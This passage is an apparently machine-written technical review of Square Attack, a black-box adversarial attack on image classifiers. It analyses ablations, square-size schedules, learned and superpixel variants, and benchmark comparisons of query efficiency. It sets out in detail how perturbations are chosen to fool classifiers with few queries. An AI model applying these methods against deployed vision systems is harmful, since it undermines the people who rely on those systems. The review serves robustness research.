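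Sahu and colleagues also provide indirect evidence from attacks. They took NES, a method that estimates the gradient by testing random directions, and replaced those directions with low-frequency waves, which vary slowly across the image. With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries, the share of images that the attack broke increased on all three networks:

| Network | Random directions | Low-frequency waves |
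|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 70.5% |
| Inception v3 | 45.0% | 53.6% |

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) likewise reports that adversarial directions are more common among low-frequency patterns, and uses this to speed up an attack that has access only to the predicted label. These results show that smooth changes are useful, but they concern smooth waves rather than squares. Sahu and colleagues regard constant square regions as an ad hoc way to exploit the correlation, and model the correlation statistically instead.

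### High-frequency patterns in the gradient

Gradients also contain fine patterns that conflict with the idea of constant blocks. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studied the gradients that researchers use to explain a classifier's decisions, and found strong high-frequency components in ResNet-50 and VGG-16, often in a checkerboard pattern. A major source was max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so passes the gradient back to a single position. Replacing it with average-pooling reduced the high-frequency components. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, which suggests that much of it comes from the architecture.

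These fine patterns may matter little for changes as large as those an attack makes. Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the classifier's output would change when they altered the input. The predictions were almost as accurate as with the full gradient, and much better than with a shuffled or random gradient. The smooth part of the gradient seems to carry most of the useful information, at least for the alterations they tested.

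Filters with a stride of 2, which move two pixels at a time, can also produce such patterns. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2×2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of the summed activations repeats these four numbers across the image:

```
+1  +1  +1  +1
+1  −1  +1  −1
+1  +1  +1  +1
+1  −1  +1  −1
```

The gradient changes sign within every 2×2 block, but a one-sign square 50 pixels wide still has an inner product of 2,500ε with it, half of what a constant gradient would give. For a square whose sign is chosen separately at each pixel, the inner product is only about 80ε. If the weights in each block were 1, −1, −1 and 1, the gradient would be the chessboard from the convergence analysis, and the one-sign square would have no effect.

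Small squares average out less of the pattern. The nine gradient values under a 3×3 square add up to 7, 5 or 1, depending on its position, so moving the square one pixel horizontally and one vertically can make the same colour seven times as effective.

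## Controlled comparisons of shape, sign and starting point

The filter and gradient arguments are reasons to use solid squares of one colour, but they don't show how many queries this saves. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the savings in an ablation study, an experiment that changes one part of a design at a time. They attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The last row of the table is the standard attack.

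| Pixels changed | Random signs | Starting point | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per pixel and channel | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per pixel and channel | uniform noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per pixel and channel | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
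| Square | one per channel | uniform noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The supplement adds three more versions, all with squares. The attack averages 129 queries when all three channels share a single sign, 90 when it starts from random squares, and 83 when it starts from horizontal stripes.

Every version in the table broke every image it attacked, so the averages all cover the same photographs.

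The average query count depends mostly on the harder images. The standard attack breaks half the images within 11 queries, and these account for at most 5.5 of the 73 queries in the average, so the harder half takes at least 135 queries per image on average. A change that helps only with easy images can therefore cut the median sharply but barely change the average.

### Grouping the pixels

The scattered versions change as many pixels as the square would, but pick them at random from the whole image. In the first stage of the attack, they change about 2,500 separate pixels instead of a square 50 pixels wide. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of grouping the pixels into a square. With one sign per channel, grouping cuts the average number of queries from 339 to 73, a factor of 4.6. With a separate sign for each pixel and channel, it cuts the average from 401 to 153, a factor of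 2.6.

The ablation does not include a search that changes one pixel at a time, and therefore far fewer values per query. The version with no grouping, no shared signs and no stripes still averages only 393 queries, far too few to test 150,528 values one by one. Changing thousands of values at once probably accounts for much of the attack's efficiency, but measuring how much would require testing a single-pixel version.

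Grouping the changed pixels into a square helps even when each pixel has its own sign, which does not follow from the gradient argument. To first order, the typical effect of random signs depends on the sum of the squared gradient entries at the changed pixels. If every pixel is equally likely to change, this sum has the same average for a square as for scattered pixels.

The filter argument offers one explanation. Squares fill many complete filter windows and scattered pixels fill almost none, so squares may cause larger changes in the filters' activations. Those changes could then affect the output through the network's nonlinear layers, an effect that a first-order calculation ignores.

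Position could also explain why squares do better than scattered pixels. Squares cover a given pixel near the middle of the image in about 8% of first-stage proposals, compared with 5% for scattered pixels. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so squares may change more of the pixels that matter. Scattering the pixels with the same bias towards the centre as squares could separate the two explanations, but the published ablation does not include this test.

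The evidence for squares over rectangles is weaker. Rectangles needed 93 queries on average, 27% more than squares. But Andriushchenko and colleagues drew the rectangles' side lengths from an exponential distribution, so area varied as well as shape. By the window count, a moderately elongated rectangle scores almost the same as a square of equal area, so shape alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Rectangles that were very thin, or much larger or smaller than the schedule specifies, could account for much of it.

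*Art-Attack* (2022) has a similar problem. This attack builds its perturbation from overlapping circles, triangles or rectangles, and its success depended considerably on the type and number of shapes. But only the circles had a limit on their size, set by a maximum radius, so the results can't show which shape works best at a given size.

### Sharing a sign

Giving all the pixels in a square the same sign within each channel cuts the average number of queries from 153 to 73. The median falls only from 15 to 11, so most of the reduction comes from the harder images. The medians and averages imply that the harder half of the images averaged about 300 queries with separate signs and about 140 with shared ones.

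Sharing can also go too far. A colour square 50 pixels wide can have one random sign, three or 7,500:

| Random signs in the square | What can vary | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole square gets lighter or darker | 129 |
| 3 | each channel moves up or down separately | 73 |
| 7,500 | every value moves up or down separately | 153 |

Sharing a sign between neighbouring pixels helps the attack, but most of the benefit is lost if the three colour channels also share a sign. The attack can then only make a square lighter or darker. This fits filters that respond to contrasts between colours, which a uniform change in brightness would affect much less.

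For scattered pixels, sharing signs made much less difference. The average fell from 401 to 339, but the median rose from 48 to 53. The gradient argument implies a small effect here, because the signs of gradient entries from distant parts of an image should be only weakly related.

Even the version with separate signs, which the convergence proof covers, had a lower median query count than the earlier attacks that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, although SignHunter had a lower average.

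### The starting point

Four versions use the standard squares and differ only in how the search begins:

| Starting point | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 91 |
| Random squares | 90 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 |
| Vertical stripes | 73 |

Starting from vertical stripes instead of noise reduces the average number of queries by 18, or 20%, and the median from 26 to 11. Random squares work no better than noise as a starting point, even though they are the best updates in the study. The ablation does not explain why vertical stripes beat horizontal ones, and the filter argument applies equally to both directions.

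Starting from stripes lowers the median number of queries more when the search that follows is slow. With scattered pixels and separate signs, stripes cut the median from 132 to 48, a reduction of 84 queries, compared with 15 when the search uses squares. The average rose from 393 to 401, but this difference is so small that a single image taking 8,000 more queries would produce it over 1,000 images.

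The effect also depends on the network. On VGG-16-BN, the standard attack needs a median of one query, so the stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images. On ResNet-50, the median is 11, so they do so on fewer than half.

### The size of the squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues also varied the initial size fraction p from 0.0125 to 0.4. For a 224×224 image, this makes the first squares between 25 and 142 pixels wide, compared with 50 at the default of 0.05. The attack averaged fewer than 140 queries at every size. Even the worst of these sizes needed fewer queries than giving each pixel its own sign, and far fewer than scattering the pixels. An attacker who doesn't know the best size for a network can therefore guess without needing many more queries, at least on networks like this one. The tested range does not include 0.8, the default in Torchattacks.

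Changing p makes all the squares larger or smaller, but they still shrink on the same schedule. None of the ten versions keeps the size fixed, so the ablation doesn't test whether shrinking the squares helps. This network would also be a poor choice for that test, because the attack succeeds on half of the images with the stripes and at most ten squares, before the schedule has had any real effect. The average of 73 queries means that at most 7.3% of the images can have lasted 1,000 queries. For the rest, the squares never became narrower than 18 pixels, so the study provides almost no evidence about the small squares used late in a long run.

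All ten versions attack the same network with the same budget, and they eventually break the same images at different speeds. This limits what the results imply for harder targets. On a network trained to resist attacks, a run may make thousands of queries with small squares and still fail, and the advantage of shared signs could be larger or smaller.

### How much is chance

Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the standard attack with ten seeds to measure how much the result depends on the random draws. It averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2 across seeds. The count for an individual image varies far more. If the draws for different images are independent, a standard deviation of 2 in an average over roughly 1,000 images implies a standard deviation of around 60 queries between runs for a typical image.

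On this basis, single runs of two equally good versions would differ by about 3 queries. The 10-query gap between horizontal and vertical stripes is unlikely to be chance, and the 20-query gap between rectangles and squares is even less likely to be. The one-query gap between noise and random squares could easily be chance. Slower versions probably vary more. If their spread grows in proportion to their average, two runs of the scattered version would typically differ by about 16 queries, twice the gap between 393 and 401.

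Variation across seeds reflects only the randomness of the search. It doesn't show how the gaps would change with other photographs, and the researchers may have chosen vertical stripes partly because they did well on images like these.

### Partial repetitions

Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, independently ran the standard attack on the same three ImageNet networks, with the same budget and query limit. The attack needed an average of 78 queries on ResNet-50 (originally 73), 218 on Inception v3 (originally 197) and 32 on VGG-16-BN (originally 31). The ResNet-50 figure is three standard deviations above the ten-seed average, so the small difference probably comes from the choice of photographs or details of the program rather than the random seed.

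Wang then painted several random squares per query instead of one:

| Squares per query | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 78 | 32 |
| 2 | 225 | 84 | 32 |
| 4 | 253 | 102 | 36 |
| 8 | 345 | 139 | 53 |
| 16 | 431 | 194 | 78 |

Adding a second square to each update raises the average number of queries only slightly, but using sixteen squares more than doubles it on ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN and nearly doubles it on Inception v3. The attack accepts or rejects all the squares together, so a few harmful squares can cause it to reject a helpful one. More squares also overwrite more of the progress the search has already made. If each square keeps its full size, sixteen of them overwrite more than half of the image in the first stage.

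The experiment therefore complements the scattered-pixel test but does not repeat it, because the pixels stay in groups while both the number of groups and the total area grow. Comparing one large square with sixteen smaller squares of the same total area would show how much of the drop in performance comes from spreading the change around. Wang also moved the halving points of the schedule but did not repeat the comparisons of signs, scattered pixels or starting points, which appear to rest on the original experiment alone.

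*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tests random squares in a different kind of search, which moves a group of candidate images towards a weighted average that favours the best of them and adds random noise to keep exploring. On ResNet-50, with noise applied to a low-resolution perturbation, this method averaged 250 queries on the images it broke. With noise made of random squares, a start from stripes, and 10 candidates instead of 50, it averaged 96 queries and broke every image. Random squares therefore seem useful outside Square Attack's own search rule too, but the improvement can't be attributed to them alone because the starting point and number of candidates also changed.

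The same experiments also tested NES, the gradient-estimating attack, on VGG-16-BN, starting from a perturbation that combined vertical stripes with 50 squares. NES failed on 14.9% of the images. On the others it averaged 2,035 queries, but the median was one, so the starting perturbation alone must have fooled the network on at least 42% of all the images. The experiments did not include a start without stripes, so they can't separate the effect of the stripes from that of the squares.

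## Replacing the schedule, the shape or the search rule

Every version of Square Attack in the original ablation shrank its updates on the same schedule and kept a change only if it lowered the loss. Researchers have since replaced these parts too, which further tests the design. Their results are easiest to interpret when the rest of the attack stayed the same, but often it did not.

### Large squares for short runs, small ones for long runs

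The most direct evidence on the shrinking schedule comes from Yatsura and colleagues. They attacked 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks, using 1,000 test images and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They ran Square Attack on each classifier with the original schedule and with AutoAttack's, which keeps the squares larger, and changed nothing else.

With a limit of 500 queries, the original schedule completes all its halvings and ends with single pixels, while AutoAttack's squares are still 10 pixels wide. AutoAttack's schedule gave lower robust accuracy on all 16 models, by 1.2 points on average. With 5,000 queries, the original schedule again ends with single pixels, and AutoAttack's ends with squares 3 or 4 pixels wide. At this limit, the original schedule gave lower robust accuracy on all 16 models, by 1.7 points on average.

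So small squares seem to help, but only after the attack has used enough queries on larger ones. Neither this comparison nor the original ablation tested squares of constant size, so the full benefit of shrinking them remains unmeasured.

### Learning the schedule

Yatsura and colleagues then replaced the hand-made schedule with two small neural networks, one for the size of each square and one for its colour. The resulting attack, Meta Square Attack, keeps the stripes, the uniformly random positions and the rule for accepting a square.

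The size network receives two numbers. One measures time, as log₂(t/5000 + 1) at query t, which rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 queries. The other is a running average of recent success:

R_t = γ·R_(t−1) + (1 − γ)·r_t/0.25,

where r_t is 1 if the latest square improved the loss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how quickly old results fade. If a quarter of the squares succeed, R settles near 1. The network has two hidden layers of 10 units, so it contains only about 150 adjustable numbers, and its output is a width between one pixel and the largest allowed. The colour network keeps a separate success average for each of the eight colours and turns them into probabilities. Every colour keeps a minimum probability, so the attack never stops trying any of them.

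Yatsura's group trained both networks on a single adversarially trained ResNet-18, using its gradients, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and runs of 1,000 queries. Square widths are normally whole numbers, so the gradient with respect to width would be zero. The researchers therefore allowed fractional widths during training and blended the border pixels. For example, a square of width 4.5 fills a 3×3 core and gives the pixels along its edges 75% of the new colour. The training rewarded only the immediate improvement from each square, not its effect on later steps. After training, the attack uses only the target model's scores, not its gradients, like the original.

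The table shows how many more points of robust accuracy the learned attack removed than the better of the two hand-made schedules. The last two columns give the gain from the learned size and the further gain from the learned colours, both calculated from the results for each model.

| Query limit | Mean gain | Range over 16 models | From size | From colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
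| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

(At 1,000 queries, the published results for individual models average to a gain of 3.7, slightly below the reported mean.)

In short runs, the learned sizes roughly halve the number of queries needed. On every model, the learned attack's robust accuracy after 500 queries is at most 0.8 points above what the better hand-made schedule reaches with 1,000. This advantage disappears in long runs. At 5,000 queries, the learned sizes with uniformly random colours do slightly worse than the original schedule on 13 of the 16 models, and the small overall gain comes from colour. The training runs were only 1,000 queries long, so the size network has to extrapolate in longer attacks, and training it on longer runs might help.

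Learning the sizes therefore helps far more than learning the colours when queries are few. The same pattern appears in the detailed ablation for one model, a large network by Gowal and colleagues. At 500 queries, learned sizes lowered its robust accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9%, and learned colours added nothing. At 5,000 queries, its robust accuracy was 67.2% under both the full learned attack and the original schedule with learned colours.

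### What the networks learned

Yatsura and colleagues tested the size network on artificial runs in which each square succeeded with a fixed probability. The squares shrank over time in every case, but more slowly when the probability was higher. This makes sense, because if large squares keep succeeding, there are still coarse improvements to make before moving on to fine detail.

They also tested whether the network could follow an unseen schedule. In this test, squares no wider than a hidden target width succeeded 40% of the time, and wider ones 10%. The network tracked both a constant and a steadily falling target reasonably well, using only the record of successes and the time.

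In an attack on one CIFAR-10 model, the colour network sampled black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. Only black and white squares move all three channels in the same direction. In the original ablation, the attack became slower when it used only these squares. The two results are compatible because a moderate preference for brightness changes can help even though the attack still needs the other colours.

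### Transfer to larger images

The inputs to both networks describe only time and success, so the networks work on images of any size. Yatsura and colleagues used them, without retraining, against two ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Classifier | Schedule | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
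|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Original, p = 0.05 | 50.6 | 48.1 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 45.2 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Learned | 43.3 | 41.7 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Original, p = 0.05 | 59.8 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 48.6 |
| ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 54.6 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 48.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Learned | 52.5 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 45.8 |

At 500 queries, the learned attack beats the original schedule by 7.3 points on both classifiers, but AutoAttack's larger squares account for more than 5 of those points. The learned attack's lead over AutoAttack's schedule is 1 to 2 points, which is less certain because the standard errors are around 1 point.

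On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the learned attack lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy after 1,000 queries from 5.1% to 0.8%. The gains were much larger in targeted attacks, where robust accuracy after 5,000 queries fell from 34.4% to 12.1%. But this test compared the learned attack only with the original schedule, which starts targeted attacks with squares just 22 pixels wide. Without results for AutoAttack's schedule, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from responding to success and how much from larger squares.

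The learned attack did slightly worse than the original schedule in a few cases, all in runs longer than those used in training. On Inception v3, it left 2.6% of images unbroken after 2,500 queries and 1.3% after 5,000, compared with 2.3% and 1.0% for the original. It was also 0.1 points behind on one of the 16 CIFAR-10 models at 5,000 queries.

For the L2 budget, Yatsura's group trained a new size network but reused the colour network. Together, the two networks beat AutoAttack's schedule by about 1.7 points at 5,000 queries on five CIFAR-10 models. Learned colours account for roughly half of that gain, so the finding that size matters more than colour applies mainly to short L-infinity runs.

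### Choosing positions

Meta Square Attack still samples positions uniformly at random, and Yatsura and colleagues leave learning them to future work. *BadPart* (2024), which attacks models that predict a number for each pixel, keeps a preset size schedule but changes how positions are sampled. It starts with uniform sampling, then favours places with high values in an error map computed from the model's pixel-by-pixel output. A classifier returns only one set of scores for the whole image, so an attacker would have to build such a map from the results of earlier squares.

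### Regions that follow the image

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces squares with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Their outlines tend to follow the edges of objects. A standard algorithm, SLIC, computes the superpixels from the original photograph by clustering pixels that are close in colour and position, which needs no queries.

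The attack first tests a copy of the image in which every value is lower by ε. It then divides the image into at most 4 superpixels, later into at most 16, 64, 256 and so on. At each level, it visits every superpixel once per colour channel, in random order, flips the sign of the perturbation there, and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse. If SLIC produces the maximum number of superpixels, the levels take 12, 48, 192 and 768 queries, so a run of 1,000 queries ends near the end of the 256-superpixel level, where each superpixel covers about as many pixels as a 14×14 square.

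Oe and colleagues tested 19 ImageNet classifiers, 18 of them trained to resist attacks, on 5,000 images with a budget of 4/255. They count images that the classifier already got wrong as successes, so robust accuracy is 100% minus their success rate. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for three of the classifiers and the mean for all 19.

| Classifier | Square Attack, 100 queries | Superpixel Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries | Superpixel Attack, 1,000 queries |
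|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 52.4 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist attacks | 58.3 | 54.7 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-18, trained to resist attacks | 48.5 | 43.9 | 41.3 | 38.0 |
| Mean of all 19 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 57.9 |

Superpixel Attack beat Square Attack on every classifier at 1,000 queries, by 2.6 points on average, and on all but the ordinary ResNet-50 at 100. (The paper's headline gain of 2.10 points is smaller because it uses the best of four competing attacks for each classifier.)

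The shape of the regions may not explain this gain, because Superpixel Attack also differs from Square Attack in its starting point, its one-channel flips and its systematic coverage of the image. A flip changes every value it covers, apart from clipping, while a random square that lands on stripes leaves about half of the signs unchanged. The regions are also still fairly large at the end of a 1,000-query run, when Square Attack's original schedule would have shrunk its squares to 3 pixels wide.

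Changing the schedule alone can affect robust accuracy more than switching between the two attacks. Yatsura's group attacked the same ResNet-18 and resistant ResNet-50 that appear in the table, and in their tests, switching from the original schedule to AutoAttack's lowered robust accuracy at 1,000 queries by more than 4 points. The Square Attack baseline in the superpixel study was also much stronger than the one Yatsura's group ran, leaving ResNet-18 with 41.3% robust accuracy instead of 48.1%. The two groups probably used different schedules, although both cite the original settings.

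A preliminary experiment by Oe and colleagues is a better test of shape because they kept their own search fixed and varied only the regions. They changed the weight that SLIC gives to position, which produced regions ranging from scattered patches of similar colour to a plain grid of squares. They attacked the resistant ResNet-18 with 500 queries per image, and the most successful regions were both compact and uniform in colour.

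They measured compactness as 4π times a region's area divided by the square of its perimeter. This gives 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. Compactness also mattered in the original ablation, where scattering the pixels was by far the most harmful change. *Art-Attack* also got its best results from many circles, though differences in size may have contributed.

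The evidence for uniform colour is harder to interpret because the measure depends on region size. It divides the square root of the summed squared colour differences by the number of pixels. If the typical colour difference stays the same, a region four times as large gets half the score and so counts as more uniform. Differences in size may explain some of the apparent benefit of uniform colour. The experiment also used one classifier and one random seed. It suggests that squares work because they are compact, and that regions fitted to the image may work somewhat better.

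*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies Square Attack's updates to the compressed image representation inside a diffusion model instead of to the pixels. The diffusion model then generates the final picture. This method sets no fixed limit on how much the pixels can change, so its success rates are not comparable with those of the original attack.

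### Changing the loss

Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, kept the squares and the search but replaced the margin with a cross-entropy loss that only pushes down the probability of the true class. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 15,000 iterations:

| Loss | Images broken |
|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 85.0% |
| The same, then a fixed wrong class | 98.0% |
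| Margin | 98.7% |

In the middle row, the attack first lowers the true class's probability. It soon switches to raising the probability of whichever wrong class leads at that point, and stays with that class. This recovers nearly all of the lost success rate. Adding the same switch to the margin did not change the success rate. The margin therefore seems to help mainly by concentrating the search on a nearby wrong class, instead of letting the probability taken from the true class spread over all 999 wrong classes.

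The choice of class matters too. In shorter runs of 10,000 iterations, aiming at a random wrong class cut the success rate from 81% to 53%. On four other networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, attacks using the cross-entropy loss succeeded on every image without any switch, so a poor choice of loss lowers the success rate only on networks that are harder to attack.

The experiment used 100 images and one random seed. The 98.7% success rate for the margin cannot come from exactly 100 images, but it matches 74 successes out of 75, so the rows may not cover the same images. A gap of more than 13 points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

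### Many candidates instead of one

Roith, Bungert and Wacker replaced Square Attack's single current image with a group of candidates in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*. Their method adds random noise to the candidates x₁, …, x_N, called particles, and moves them towards a weighted average, the consensus point:

c = Σ xₙ·exp(−α·f(xₙ)) / Σ exp(−α·f(xₙ)),

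where f is the loss. With α = 10 and three particles whose losses are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. As α grows, the best particle takes nearly all the weight.

One version searches over arrangements of 50 squares. Each particle consists of 150 numbers, the side length and two coordinates of each square. The attack draws the colours and background stripes at the start and keeps them fixed. Roith and colleagues also ran NES and consensus hopping in the same space, two methods that repeatedly sample around a single point. Another version uses whole images as particles and random squares as noise, with square sizes that follow Square Attack's schedule.

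The table gives results on ImageNet with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts cover successful attacks only, and the figures for Square Attack come from the original paper.

| Method | Network | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, 50 squares | Inception v3 | 20.9% | 380 | 20 |
| Particles, 50 squares | ResNet-50 | 9.5% | 293 | 10 |
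| Particles, 50 squares | VGG-16-BN | 4.5% | 182 | 10 |
| Particles, random-square noise | Inception v3 | 1.2% | 227 | 30 |
| Particles, random-square noise | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 96 | 10 |
| Particles, random-square noise | VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 40 | 5 |
| Square Attack | Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| Square Attack | VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

Plain random search had the lowest average number of queries on every network, and no method had a lower failure rate. The particle methods beat it only on some medians, with 10 queries against 11 on ResNet-50, and 20 against 24 on Inception v3 for the 50-square version. The median of 20 excludes the fifth of the images on which that version failed. NES and consensus hopping did much worse, failing on 17% to 18% of images on ResNet-50 and about 30% on Inception v3.

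The way the 50-square version represents the perturbation probably weakens it as much as its search rule does. It cannot change a square's colour or use more than 50 squares. It also adds the squares to the stripes and clips the sum, while Square Attack overwrites the existing values. If the stripes have the full amplitude ε, a square of the opposite sign cancels them where they overlap, which returns those pixels to their original values and leaves part of the allowed perturbation unused.

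Random-square noise removes these limits, and most of the gap disappears. This version also uses fewer particles and a setting that makes α larger, and both changes bring the method closer to following the single best image, as Square Attack does. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that averaging several candidates improves on the original rule, at least for untargeted attacks on these three networks.

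A direct search over pixel values that uses averaging and no squares did nearly as well as Square Attack on a small problem. It reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits to 88.53%, compared with 88.25% for Square Attack. Both attacks could use up to a million queries per image. With that many queries and only 784 pixels, changing large groups of values at once matters much less.

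### Learning from rejected queries

Random search discards the result of every square it rejects. Krone and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning attack, which they call RIBA, that uses these results. For each image, RIBA trains a small network, the critic, to predict the margin that a given perturbation will produce. It also maintains a probability distribution over perturbations and shifts it towards those the critic rates highly. Between queries, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the distribution 120 times using stored results from earlier queries, which takes computing time but no extra queries.

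On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, both attacks broke every image, but RIBA needed 107 queries on average and Square Attack 147. This was also the network on which Krone's group tuned RIBA's settings, which may have helped it. On Inception v3 the result was mixed:

| Images | Square Attack, average queries | RIBA, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All successful attacks | 221 | 239 |
| Hardest 5% | 2,779 | 2,069 |
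| Remaining 95% (calculated) | about 86 | about 143 |

Square Attack was faster on most images, which Krone and colleagues attribute to its starting stripes, but RIBA was faster on the hard ones, where a run is long enough for the critic to learn something useful. RIBA also moves neighbouring pixels together, because on ImageNet it searches at 32×32 and enlarges the result. However, it uses neither stripes nor squares, so the comparison does not isolate the value of remembering rejected queries. An attack that started from stripes and used a critic to choose among random squares would be a more direct test.

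## Benchmarks against other attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with other L-infinity attacks in the same setting as the ablation study, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the results from the final version of their paper, dated July 2020. Each cell lists the average number of queries, the median and the failure rate, in that order. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

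| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 / 218 / 3.4% | 727 / 136 / 1.4% | 394 / 36 / 2.0% |
| Parsimonious | 722 / 237 / 1.5% | – | – |
| Evolution strategy, any value | 630 / 259 / 0.8% | 270 / 143 / 0.0% | 219 / 107 / 0.1% |
| Evolution strategy, signs only | 424 / 20 / 2.3% | 417 / 20 / 1.2% | 211 / 2 / 0.5% |
| SignHunter | 471 / 95 / 1.0% | 129 / 39 / 0.1% | 95 / 43 / 0.3% |
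| Square Attack | 197 / 24 / 0.3% | 73 / 11 / 0.0% | 31 / 1 / 0.0% |

"Parsimonious" is the attack by Moon and colleagues, which flips the signs of tiles. Both evolution strategies come from Meunier and colleagues. One can give a tile any value between −ε and ε, and it learns which tiles should change together. The other sets each tile to either −ε or ε.

Square Attack uses the fewest queries on average on every network, and no other attack has a lower failure rate. On Inception v3, the evolution strategy that chooses signs has a lower median, 20 queries against 24, but it fails on 2.3% of the images and uses more than twice as many queries on average.

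On VGG-16-BN, Square Attack has a median of 1 query, achieved by the stripes alone, and the sign-choosing evolution strategy has a median of 2. This network therefore seems to have little resistance to coarse patterns of this strength. A benchmark this easy can rank attacks by speed, but it gives little evidence of which would succeed on a harder network.

The figures for Parsimonious, SignHunter and the evolution strategies come from those attacks' own papers, so the attacks were not all tested on the same images. This probably matters little, because when Zheng and colleagues repeated their benchmark on five random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, the attacks' results varied only slightly. Later tests by Wang and by Krone and colleagues also reproduced Square Attack's own figures fairly well.

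### How the headline changed

The first version of the paper, from November 2019, reported that Square Attack improved average query efficiency by a factor of "at least 2 and up to 7" over the attack by Meunier and colleagues. The final version reports a factor of 1.8 to 3 over SignHunter.

The claimed advantage shrank because the comparison is now with a different attack. In the July 2020 table, the sign-choosing evolution strategy still needs 2.2, 5.7 and 6.8 times as many queries as Square Attack on the three networks, which matches the old headline claim. SignHunter needs 2.4, 1.8 and 3.1 times as many. The smaller claim is fairer because SignHunter needs fewer queries than the evolution strategy on ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN.

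Another of Meunier's attacks is a more informative comparison because its search rule is almost the same as Square Attack's. It keeps one current perturbation, adds random noise to a grid of tiles, and accepts the result if it is better. The noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which mixes many small changes with occasional very large ones. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* lists the attack's average query counts as 510, 218 and 67, or 2.2 to 3 times Square Attack's. Since both attacks accept or reject one candidate at a time, most of that difference presumably comes from the changes they propose and their starting points.

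### What averages over successes hide

Roith and colleagues found an extreme case of the bias in favour of weak attacks when they let attacks on Inception v3 change only one pixel. Their own particle method succeeded on 7.5% of images and a search with Cauchy noise on 4.3%. Over successful runs alone, the particle method averaged 1,131 queries, about 35 times the Cauchy search's 32. With failed runs included, the particle method averaged slightly fewer queries, 9,325 against 9,571.

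The same correction changes the order in the L-infinity comparison. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the approximate averages on Inception v3 are:

| Attack | Successes only | Failures included |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 1,260 |
| Parsimonious | 722 | 860 |
| Evolution strategy, any value | 630 | 710 |
| Evolution strategy, signs only | 424 | 640 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 570 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 230 |

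When queries spent on failed attacks are included, SignHunter beats the sign-choosing evolution strategy, which had looked faster without them. Square Attack's lead over SignHunter also grows a little, to factors of about 2.5, 1.9 and 4 on the three networks. The final headline result therefore, if anything, slightly understates Square Attack's advantage for an attacker who must count those queries.

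Zheng and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs by the number of queries that attacks on ResNet-50 needed, and found some on which every method failed or needed a great many queries. Plots of the network's decisions around these photographs showed that they were far from any boundary with another class, while the easy ones were close to several. A stronger attack succeeds on more of these distant images, which need many queries, so its average query count over successful attacks can be higher than a weaker attack's.

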